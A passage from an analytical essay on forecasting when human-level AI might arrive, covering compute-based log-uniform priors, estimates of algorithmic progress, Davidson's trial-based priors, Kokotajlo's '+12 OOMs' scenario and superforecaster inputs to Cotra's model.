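Carl Shulman argued for such a limit thirteen years before he gave Patel the compute-based argument. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a forecast by several AI researchers that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. The researchers reasoned that hardware as powerful as a human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that human-level software would follow within another two.

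Anders Sandberg summarised their talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He found the hardware forecast plausible but doubted that software would follow so quickly. Faster computers had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but new software had often produced bigger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg thought this was because AI depends on rare inventions that build on each other. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand people working for ten, and a researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next has to wait for it.

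The billionfold growth in computing power is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems. The formula predicts only that success comes at some unknown threshold, not that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. A forecaster who started with a range of 20 orders of magnitude would have given a 55% chance that the first nine would pass without success.

Wasted effort doesn't change the formula's result either, if it discounts every order of magnitude of compute by the same proportion. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for parallel researchers duplicating each other's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. If ten times the compute yields only as much useful search as 3.2 times would without duplication, each order of magnitude counts for half. This halves both the seven orders covered in the running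 example and the fourteen that remain, so the chance is still 50%.

A long sequence of necessary experiments is a more serious problem. If human-level AI requires fifty successive three-month experiments, it will take twelve and a half years no matter how many chips developers have. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance that such a delay will last beyond the decade, regardless of the compute required, should multiply the 50% estimate by 0.8, which gives 40%.

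Phil Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that researchers can use only a certain amount of effort productively unless they have ways to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. He thinks these methods have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of people and equipment limited research more. His examples of such methods include Anthropic's teams of AI agents, which let one project use more compute at once.

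### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a model needs to reach the same performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that people had tested on the same collections of text. They started from an equation for a model's prediction error, or loss:

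loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. They assumed that better methods make each unit of N and D a fixed percentage more effective every year, and fitted those percentages to the data. They found that the required compute halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of 2.8x a year (1.8x to 5.3x). Erdil and Besiroglu had found a similar rate for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), with effective compute doubling every nine months (interval about 4 to 25 months).

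Later estimates are mostly higher. Anson Ho collected them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Some researchers fitted equations, as the 2024 study did. Others, including Aaron Scher, picked a level of performance and measured how quickly the amount of compute used to reach it fell.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain in efficiency | Interval | Orders of magnitude per decade |
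|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Fitted equation | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%, recalculated) | 4.8 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Fitted equation | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) | 4.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted equation | 6x | 2x to 50x (95%, across model families) | 7.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Direct comparison of models | 10x | 2x to 400x (range of estimates) | 10 |
| Scher, 2025 | Comparison at equal performance, then judgement | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) | 13 |
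| Ho, 2026 | Judgement, including all training stages | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) | 10 |

Direct comparisons between models can give absurd rates of improvement. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and it performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, the improvement would be more than 200 million times. The fitted equations assume that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could distort the result in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower than his 2024 estimate.

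Some of the gain also depends on which training runs researchers count. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute. That is roughly a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if researchers count only DistilBERT's training. But developers had to train BERT first, and total search compute includes both runs, which together took about 103% of BERT's compute, so there was no saving on that measure.

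Even a reliable rate would not show that more computing caused the improvement, because computing, the number of researchers and spending on data all grew during the same years.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the gains. They took a small Transformer, the network design that most language models use, and replaced its modern features with older ones. Most features reduced the required compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

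They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this widening gap to typical 2023 budgets of about 10^22 FLOP and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360x since 2012. The switch to Transformers contributed 352x, a better balance between model size and training data 3.7x, and the rest 2.6x. The total is equivalent to 2.1x a year for a developer whose budget kept growing. With a budget fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period might have been only 20x, or 1.3x a year.

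Developers can therefore get more from an old invention by using more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with Transformers that use only part of the network for each word. As compute budgets grow, the advantage of these models over LSTMs rises by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. Someone who compares them with LSTMs will measure rapid algorithmic progress even in years without new inventions.

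The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation is long, and the study did not test improvements in data. Other evidence points to faster progress on modest computing budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. It suggests that developers may have found so many methods that favour large budgets because their budgets were growing. Developers with a fixed budget would have more reason to look for methods that suit it.

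The Chinese company DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, it trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1. But DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale, so this example is evidence both for and against the view that more computing helps find better algorithms.

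If large gains depend on scale, the formula's assumption becomes more plausible in one respect, because researchers with little compute may reject an algorithm that would outperform the alternatives in a bigger experiment. A slowdown in computing would then also slow the discovery of better methods.

### What past discoveries cost

Many useful inventions took little compute to demonstrate. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computation in the inventors' published experiments. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 chip running at a fifth of its peak speed could perform in a little over two days. Nine innovations needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.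 About half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues expect that they could slow it substantially. They disagree partly because they measured different things. A small experiment may be enough to show that an invention works, even if the invention saves the most computation in a very large one.

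Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and the earlier research behind each invention. Both belong in the search total, and the failures may have used far more computation than the success. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount needed has grown 2.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 3.4x. This could mean that good ideas now take more computation to find, or only that researchers use the chips they have.

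### Automated search

Programs that search for better algorithms test more directly what computation can find. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google had one neural network propose designs for others that classify small images. They trained 12,800 designs, 800 at a time, and the best made slightly fewer errors than the best comparable human design. In 2020, another Google team started with simple mathematical operations and repeatedly mutated and selected programs made from them. The search found small neural networks with a standard training method, which people had discovered decades earlier. Both results show that computation can find working algorithms, though on small problems where testing each candidate takes little computation.

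Newer systems use language models to suggest changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). It would take about 230 gains of this size, compounded, to reach one order of magnitude.

In July 2026, the test organisation METR measured how returns change with spending by giving AI agents the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with these volunteers that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first but stopped making much progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run on their own computing and experiments.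 The curve of progress against spending comes from a single run on one task.

This result conflicts with the idea that every tenfold increase in search adds the same chance of success. Once the agents had found the easy improvements, ten times the spending on the same agents would have achieved very little. A more capable agent might find improvements that earlier ones missed, so progress may depend on developers also using extra compute to build better agents.

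The laboratories' own test results are similarly mixed. In documents on their 2026 models, Anthropic and OpenAI report that the models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

### Researchers and experimental compute

If extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, compute is less of a limit. Whitfill and Wu tested this with 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above one, either input can largely replace the other, and if it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

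Whitfill and Wu's answer depends on how they define the compute input. Using raw compute, they got 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as one would expect if it can replace labour. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of these near-full-size experiments as the input, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

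The data cannot show which definition is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 suggests a very different ratio. The assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which particularly weakens the result of −0.10.

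A value near zero would support treating compute as the limit in the log-uniform estimate. A value of 2.58 would mean that adding researchers or improving their skills also advances the search, so a forecaster who tracks only compute would miss some of the progress.

Intermediate values still allow large gains from labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which compute and labour are mild complements. Unlimited AI researchers would then speed up software progress about 30 times, compressing a decade of progress into about four months. The formula gives this limit (2^5, or 32) if labour and compute have equal weight.

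### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI systems that do research could turn compute into research labour, which would ease the bottleneck Shulman and Sandberg described. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the hypothesis that such systems could keep improving their successors through software alone.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1%. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. For that rise to produce the next 1% gain in efficiency, each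 point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In the company's own survey, staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey probably overstates the gain. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, and even 2x would imply only about 4% per point.

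The comparison with the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below Anthropic's figure but still above METR's. Effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

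The laboratories' other figures also suggest growing use, but they are self-reported and hard to convert into research progress. Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. More code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries, and choosing well among research options is only part of finding a new method.

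### Counting better algorithms once

Adding algorithmic gains to search compute, as in the comparison with Aschenbrenner's estimate, may count the same progress twice. If the unknown requirement is the total physical computation of the search, the forecaster should leave the gains out. If it is the compute for one training run with today's methods, the forecaster should include them, because better algorithms reduce the compute developers need.

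Suppose that, on the middle path, the search total and the largest training run both start at 10^27 FLOP and grow by three orders of magnitude in the decade. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they add another 4.8 orders, so effective compute grows by 7.8 orders of magnitude.

| What the forecaster counts | Orders covered | Remaining range | Chance in the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical search compute, with the bound at 10^41 | 3.0 | 14 | 21% |
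| Effective compute, with the same physical bound | 7.8 | 14 | 56% |
| Effective compute, with the bound converted too | 7.8 | 36.4 | 21% |
| Training compute with today's methods, with the bound at 10^41 | 7.8 | 14 | 56% |

The second row double-counts algorithmic gains by adding them to the orders covered while leaving the bound in physical FLOP. The third row corrects this. If three orders of physical compute bring 4.8 orders of algorithmic gains, fourteen would bring 22.4 at the same rate, so the remaining range is 36.4 orders of effective compute. The chance is then the same as in the first row.

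The last row uses the same arithmetic as the mistaken one, but it is valid if the forecaster has a reason to think a single run of 10^41 FLOP with today's methods would succeed. The evolution estimate is not such a reason, because its 10^41 FLOP covers a whole search, not one training run.

The estimate also depends on the starting date, because Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 methods. Using them now means including the gains since then. Six years of threefold annual gains amount to 2.9 orders of magnitude, which shortens the remaining range to 11.1 orders and raises the chance to 70%.

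Stating the requirement as training compute also makes the forecast depend on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which nobody knows well. With the bound at 10^41 for today's methods, the chance is 43% if efficiency doubles every year and 93% if it grows tenfold every year. Neither rate is likely to stay constant if much of the gain comes from scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, compute budgets grew by about 6.7 orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023 and algorithmic efficiency grew by 3.5, or roughly half an order for each order of compute. If that relationship continued on the middle path, better algorithms would add 1.6 orders instead of 4.8, and the chance would be 33%.

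## How far the answer moves with the bounds and the model

On the middle path, search compute grows by three orders of magnitude in ten years. With an upper bound of 10^41 FLOP, the log-uniform prior then gives human-level AI a 21% chance in that time. Other values for the growth and the bound are defensible, and the table shows how the chance changes with them. It assumes that the search has used 10^27 FLOP so far and that the prior puts no probability above the bound. A bound of 10^35 suits someone who thinks engineers can succeed with six orders of magnitude less compute than the usual estimate for evolution, while 10^50 suits someone who thinks engineers would have to simulate neurons in detail.

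| Growth over ten years | Bound at 10^35 | Bound at 10^41 | Bound at 10^50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 orders (fivefold every year) | 88% | 50% | 30% |
| 4.5 orders (high path) | 56% | 32% | 20% |
| 3.0 orders (middle path) | 38% | 21% | 13% |
| 2.1 orders (low path) | 26% | 15% | 9% |
| 1.5 orders (one per 6.7 years) | 19% | 11% | 7% |

Adding an order of magnitude of growth in computing power changes the answer more than adding one to the upper bound. Starting from 21%, the extra growth raises the chance to 29%, while raising the bound to 10^42 lowers it only to 20%. The chance is k/R, where k is the number of orders of magnitude covered by growth and R is the number in the remaining range. A small increase in k raises the chance at a rate of 1/R, while a small increase in R lowers it at a rate of k/R². The second rate is smaller because it equals the first multiplied by the chance.

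Forecasters know much less about the bound than about growth in computing power. The low and high growth paths differ by 2.4 orders of magnitude, which changes the answer by a factor of 2.1. The bounds in the table differ by 15 orders of magnitude, which changes it by a factor of 2.9. The bound therefore affects the result most, unless a forecaster considers the top and bottom growth rows plausible. Growth then matters more, changing the answer by a factor of 4.7. Limits on money and electricity make the top row less likely, and chips already on order make the bottom row less likely.

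The starting point matters less, unless the bound is close. Starting from 10^28.5 FLOP, the estimate for the whole field, raises the probability on the middle path from 21% to 24% if the bound is 10^41, and from 38% to 46% if it is 10^35. Changing what the requirement measures can have a larger effect than all of these. If the bound applies to one training run with 2020 methods, the middle path gives 70%, as in the earlier calculation with algorithmic gains.

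### An uncertain upper bound

A forecaster who cannot choose between upper bounds of 10^35 and 10^50 might take the midpoint on the logarithmic scale, 10^42.5. Seven more orders of magnitude of computing power would then give a chance of 7/15.5, or 45%. Calculating the chance under each bound and averaging the two gives a higher figure.

Suppose that the lower bound was 10^20 FLOP and that, before the search began, the forecaster thought the two upper bounds equally likely. The possible ranges were then 15 and 30 orders of magnitude long. By 10^27, the search has covered seven orders without success. The chance of failing for that long was 8/15, or 53%, if the range ended at 10^35, and 23/30, or 77%, if it ended at 10^50. Failure so far is therefore evidence for the higher bound, and the weights move from 50% each to 41% for 10^35 and 59% for 10^50. For the next seven orders,

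chance of success = 0.41 × 7/8 + 0.59 × 7/23 = 54%

On the middle path, the same weights give 23%, compared with 19% for the single bound at 10^42.5.

The lower bound affects this result even though the search has already passed it. With one upper bound, it drops out of the formula because it changes the probability of every remaining possibility by the same proportion. With two, it also determines how likely the search was to have failed so far under each. If the range began at 10^26, the search has covered little of the range under either upper bound, so the weights are 48% and 52% and the chance for the next seven orders of magnitude is 58%. If it began at 10^10, the weights are 36% and 64% and the chance is 51%. A lower starting point brings the answer closer to the 45% for the midpoint bound. A forecaster who considers the two upper bounds equally likely today, after taking the failures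 into account, can ignore the lower bound and gets 59%.

Uncertainty about the bound also changes how the forecast should respond to later failures. With a single firm bound, the chance of success in the next order of magnitude rises as the search continues without success. With the two bounds here, that chance is 8% today and rises to 17% if the search reaches 10^34 without success, because only one order of magnitude would remain below the nearer bound. If the search passes 10^35 without success, the nearer bound is wrong, and the chance falls to 7%.

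### A model with trials instead of a threshold

All of these figures assume that the probability is spread evenly over orders of magnitude of computing power, up to some limit. Davidson's 2021 report is the fullest treatment of how forecasts change when the forecaster doubts this kind of model as well as its inputs. He first applies Laplace's rule of succession to years of research, starting from the assumption that every value for the yearly chance of success is equally likely. After 64 failed years, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2036. But it also implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

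Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, called the first-trial probability. The forecaster also chooses when the trials began, what counts as a trial, and how quickly failures should lower the estimate. A number called the virtual successes controls this last choice. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures

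chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the effect of v, the number of virtual successes, with a first-trial probability of 1/100. A hundred failures lower the chance to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. A forecaster who assumes more virtual successes is surer of the initial estimate, so failures change it less.

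In his central case for calendar years, Davidson uses one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance is 1/364 in the next year, 1/365 in the year after that, and so on. The chance that all of the next sixteen years fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

which leaves 16/379, or 4%, for success by 2036. With half a virtual success, it would be about 3.6%.

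For any other N, the chance over the same sixteen years is 16/(N + 79). It is 1.5% if N is 1,000 and 9% if N is 100. It cannot exceed 20%, however optimistic the forecaster was in 1956, because 64 years of failure are strong evidence against a high yearly chance. But a forecaster who expected the search to take thousands of years can get a figure as close to zero as they like.

Davidson prefers first-trial probabilities between 1/1,000 and 1/100. He chose this range by looking at other ambitious goals, including technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, technologies that transformed work and society, and well-known mathematical conjectures. This subjective choice affects his results more than any other. Epoch AI gives 4% as his best guess for the first-trial probability, but 4% is his result for the whole sixteen years to 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would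 have given 15% over that period.

The starting date matters when the first-trial probability is high. With N at 100, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the result from 9% to 12%, because the forecaster then has only 20 failures to learn from. Davidson considers 2000 because by then people could afford roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. Starting much earlier than 1956 makes little difference if the forecaster gives less weight to years in which few people could have contributed.

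### Counting compute in percentages

In the version closest to the log-uniform estimate, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson relates this choice to a common economic model of research. Write A for the level of AI technology and C for that largest amount of compute. The model is

dA/dt = δ · (dC/dt) · A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ describes how earlier progress affects later progress. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make the next ones easier, and if it is negative, they make them harder. As long as φ is less than one, A is proportional to C^(1/(1−φ)), ignoring the small amount of technology at the start. Each 1% increase in compute then improves the technology by the same percentage, at any level of compute. With φ at 0.5, the improvement is 2.01%. Davidson also assumes that every 1% improvement in the technology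 has the same unknown chance of producing human-level AI, so every 1% increase in compute does too.

Each trial must be defined as a percentage increase in computing power if the forecaster doesn't know the order of magnitude of the requirement. If a trial were a fixed number of FLOP, then with one virtual success, 82% of the initial probability would lie within a factor of ten of the median. That distribution is too narrow for someone who can't choose between 10^30 and 10^40 FLOP.

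Both this model and the log-uniform prior therefore measure progress in orders of magnitude. Let M be the number of orders from the start of the search to the point where the forecaster originally expected an even chance of success. Let f be the orders that the search has covered without success, and k the orders it will cover next. With one virtual success,

chance of success = k / (M + f + k)

Past failures make the denominator larger, so they lower the chance instead of raising it as they do under the log-uniform prior.

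In one application, Davidson starts the search at 10^21 FLOP and gives it an even chance of success by 10^41, so M is 20. With the same 2.7 orders of magnitude already covered and the same growth by 2036 as in his log-uniform calculation, the chance of success by 2036 is 3.3/26, or 13%, on his conservative spending assumption and 6.3/29, or 22%, on his aggressive one. The log-uniform prior gave 15% and 29%.

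However, the log-uniform calculation gives an 80% chance of success by 10^41, while the trial calculation gives only 50%. Davidson explains that the trial model works badly when success is very likely by the chosen end-point. If the search starts at 10^20 and the forecaster is 90% sure of success by 10^40, the trial model puts more than half of the probability below 10^23. Under the same assumptions, a log-uniform prior reaches 50% at about 10^31.

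To isolate the effect of the model, a forecaster can give the log-uniform prior the same 50% probability as the trial model that the requirement is above 10^41 FLOP. Starting from today's 10^27 FLOP, both models then give a 21% chance of success within seven more orders of magnitude. Within three more orders, the chance is 10% under the trial model and 9% under the log-uniform prior. The gap is wider later on. If the first seven orders pass without success, the chance of success in the next seven is 18% under the trial model and 26% under the log-uniform prior.

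Davidson likewise argues in an appendix that his results depend mainly on his inputs, not on the framework. He treats the trials as one way to generate beta-geometric distributions over the total input required. A forecaster can accept such a distribution as a reasonable description of their uncertainty without believing that research consists of trials.

### Combining the models

Davidson ran his model with trials defined by calendar years, by researcher-years and by compute. A researcher-year trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done so far. That total was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so this definition gives more trials by 2036 than it would in a typical field. Compute was growing faster still. The table shows the chance of human-level AI by 2036.

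| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central 15% for compute is an average of several methods. One is the log-uniform prior, which gave 22% when Davidson weighted his two spending assumptions equally. Versions based on the evolution and lifetime anchors gave about 17% and 12% respectively. The remaining method compares compute with research effort. OpenAI found that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. AI researcher-years roughly doubled in that time. Davidson therefore assumed that one doubling of research effort was worth about five doublings of compute, which gave about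 10%.

To combine the models, he gave 30% of the initial weight to each kind of trial and 10% to human-level AI being impossible. He then adjusted these weights for the failures up to 2020, as in the example with two upper bounds. A model loses weight if it gave a high probability of success by 2020. In one test, he gave equal weight to the central calendar-year model and an optimistic compute model that started in 1956. By 2020, the compute model's share had fallen to 23%. When he replaced it with the model that starts at 10^21 FLOP, the new model's share rose to 55%, because so little of its search had taken place.

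Davidson uses the example of a button to show why the weights have to change. Suppose someone gives 50% weight to the hypothesis that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and 50% to the hypothesis that the button never makes one. If the weights stay fixed, each press has a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance of at least one sound in three presses is 58%. This contradicts the person's belief that there is a 50% chance the button never makes a sound, which means the chance of hearing one can't exceed 50%. Someone who bet on both beliefs could be certain to lose money.

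His overall estimate was an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. For the low figure, he ignored compute, used a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and gave 20% of the weight to human-level AI being impossible. For the high figure, he used 1/100, put most of the weight on compute and researcher-years, and mostly assumed a late start. The range reflects assumptions he considers defensible and is not a calculated confidence interval.

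He also calculated that the estimate falls from 8% to 4.6% if nobody builds human-level AI by 2025. That condition now holds, but his assumptions about compute are out of date. On his conservative assumption, the largest training run would reach about 6 × 10^26 FLOP by 2036. Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10^26 by the summer of 2025, so nearly sixteen years' worth of trials took place in five years. Updating his log-uniform calculation to 10^27 FLOP and adding the middle path's three orders of magnitude gives a 16% chance for the next decade. His trial model with the evolution anchor gives 10%.

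### Objections to independent trials

In his reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of the academics who reviewed the report, Davidson discusses the objection that AI research is not a series of trials with a constant chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, so the chance was surely much lower in 1957 than in 1990, but his basic model gives the first year the highest chance.

He tested this by supposing that human-level AI requires several independent breakthroughs, each of unknown difficulty, while keeping the chance of success within the first hundred years the same. In the central calendar-year case, the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one breakthrough to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because requiring several breakthroughs moves probability from the earliest years to later ones. When the breakthroughs must come in a fixed order, the yearly chance after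 fifty years is within about a factor of two of the basic model's.

These reassuring results hold only if the forecaster doesn't know how many breakthroughs are still missing. If the forecaster knows that three remain, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of making all three by then is only 0.8%. The answer would be the same if researchers had already made 997 others, because the calculation treats the difficulty of each breakthrough as unrelated to the rest. That independence is hard to believe, but the example shows how much a forecast can fall when the forecaster knows specifically what is missing.

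The log-uniform estimate has the same problem because it assumes a single threshold. Suppose instead that human-level AI requires two discoveries, and that the compute needed for each is independently log-uniform between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP. The chance of having both is 9% by 10^27 FLOP and 42% by 10^34. If we know only that at least one is missing at 10^27, the chance of reaching human-level AI within the next seven orders of magnitude is (42% − 9%)/91%, or 37%, compared with 50% for a single threshold. If we know that both are missing, the chance is 25%.

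Davidson also answers the worry that his method would give a sizeable chance to absurd events, such as someone finding the philosopher's stone. He replies that a forecaster would choose different inputs for such an event, because people searched for the stone for centuries, no serious field of science now expects to find it, and it is probably impossible. This is reasonable, but it confirms that the results depend on judgements the method cannot supply.

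### What twelve more orders of magnitude would achieve

A forecaster can also test an upper bound by imagining what engineers would do with that much compute. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), Daniel Kokotajlo supposes that every computer became a trillion times faster in 2016, with a matching increase in memory. Researchers would have only the ideas of the following few years, but a project like GPT-3 could use 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23. He asks how likely they would have been to build transformative AI by the end of 2020.

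Kokotajlo describes five projects that might succeed. One trains a network the size of a human brain on all 30,000 games in an online store, and then on text and video. Another trains a language model with almost a million times as many parameters as GPT-3 and has copies of it divide up tasks. A third simulates evolution, but the simulation would have to be a million times more efficient than the original, since Cotra's estimate for evolution is 10^41 FLOP. A fourth automates engineering design, and the fifth starts from a rough brain scan and searches for a working simulation.

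Kokotajlo puts the chance that at least one would produce transformative AI at 90%, or 99% if he ignored other people's disagreement. Cotra's distribution has its median at about 10^35 FLOP, so it gives a 50% chance that this much computing power is enough. Kokotajlo estimates that raising that chance to 80% brings her median date forward by about ten years, from roughly 2050 to 2040. He moves 30 percentage points of probability from above 10^35 FLOP to below it, and spreads them in proportion to the probability already there. The chance of transformative AI by the date to which her model gave 30% then rises to 48%.

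If the search starts from 10^27 FLOP, his 90% corresponds to an upper bound just below 10^36 FLOP in the log-uniform estimate. The middle path would then give a 34% chance for the decade instead of 21%. The conversion is approximate because his scenario also gives every failed experiment a trillion times more compute, so the whole search would use more than 10^35 FLOP.

In the comments, Rohin Shah challenged the brain simulation using the example of a nematode, which has 302 neurons. By his calculation, simulating 100 generations of 100 worm brains for a day each would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost around $3, yet as far as he knew nobody had produced a simulated worm that behaved like a real one. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because a worm's genes can specify each of its few neurons individually. Shah replied that the simulation would cost only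 $300 even if it were a hundred times harder. He expected it to fail because nobody knows enough about how to connect the neurons or supply their inputs, and searching every possibility would use up the budget.

This is a strong objection to the brain simulation, which Kokotajlo already considered the least likely of the five to work. It hardly applies to the game player or the language model. For these, he later named a different risk, that performance might stop improving with scale. He gave this perhaps a 20% chance of happening within the first six orders of magnitude.

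Another commenter asked why the answer should matter soon, given that computing power had historically grown by only about two orders of magnitude a decade. At that pace, the twelve orders would take about 60 to 75 years. Kokotajlo expected higher spending to speed up the growth, and thought that if six or eight more orders were enough, transformative AI would probably arrive by 2030.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Grok 4 used about 3.2 orders of magnitude more. If algorithms improved threefold a year over the five years between them, they added the equivalent of another 2.4 orders. Developers would then have covered about half of the twelve orders without reaching transformative AI. Someone who had spread a 90% chance evenly over the twelve should by now have lowered it to 82%, because ruling out the first half removes 45 points from both the 90 and the total of 100, leaving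 45 out of 55.

### Cotra's model with other people's inputs

Kokotajlo's question changes the compute requirement in Cotra's model but keeps her growth assumptions. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, keeps Cotra's distribution for the compute required and changes the growth assumptions. The institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. Some of its questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these. Hadshar put their median answers into the model.

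| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

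With the superforecasters' inputs instead of Cotra's, the chance that developers can afford the required compute by 2050 falls from about 46% to about 20%, and the median date moves from 2050 to about 2090. The most and least aggressive inputs, equivalent to a 90% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median, give a chance by 2050 of 32% and 7%. Most of the change comes from slower growth in spending, followed by the slower fall in prices. Physical compute grows by 2.4 orders of magnitude per decade with Cotra's figures for spending and prices, and by 1.1 with the superforecasters'. In the log-uniform estimate, with a start at 10^27 and the bound at 10^41, these rates give chances of 17% and 8% for a decade.

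Some of the gap comes from differences between the questions. The tournament asked for the retail price of chips, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay two to three times less. The tournament also asked about algorithms for one image-recognition test, where progress is probably easier than for AI in general.

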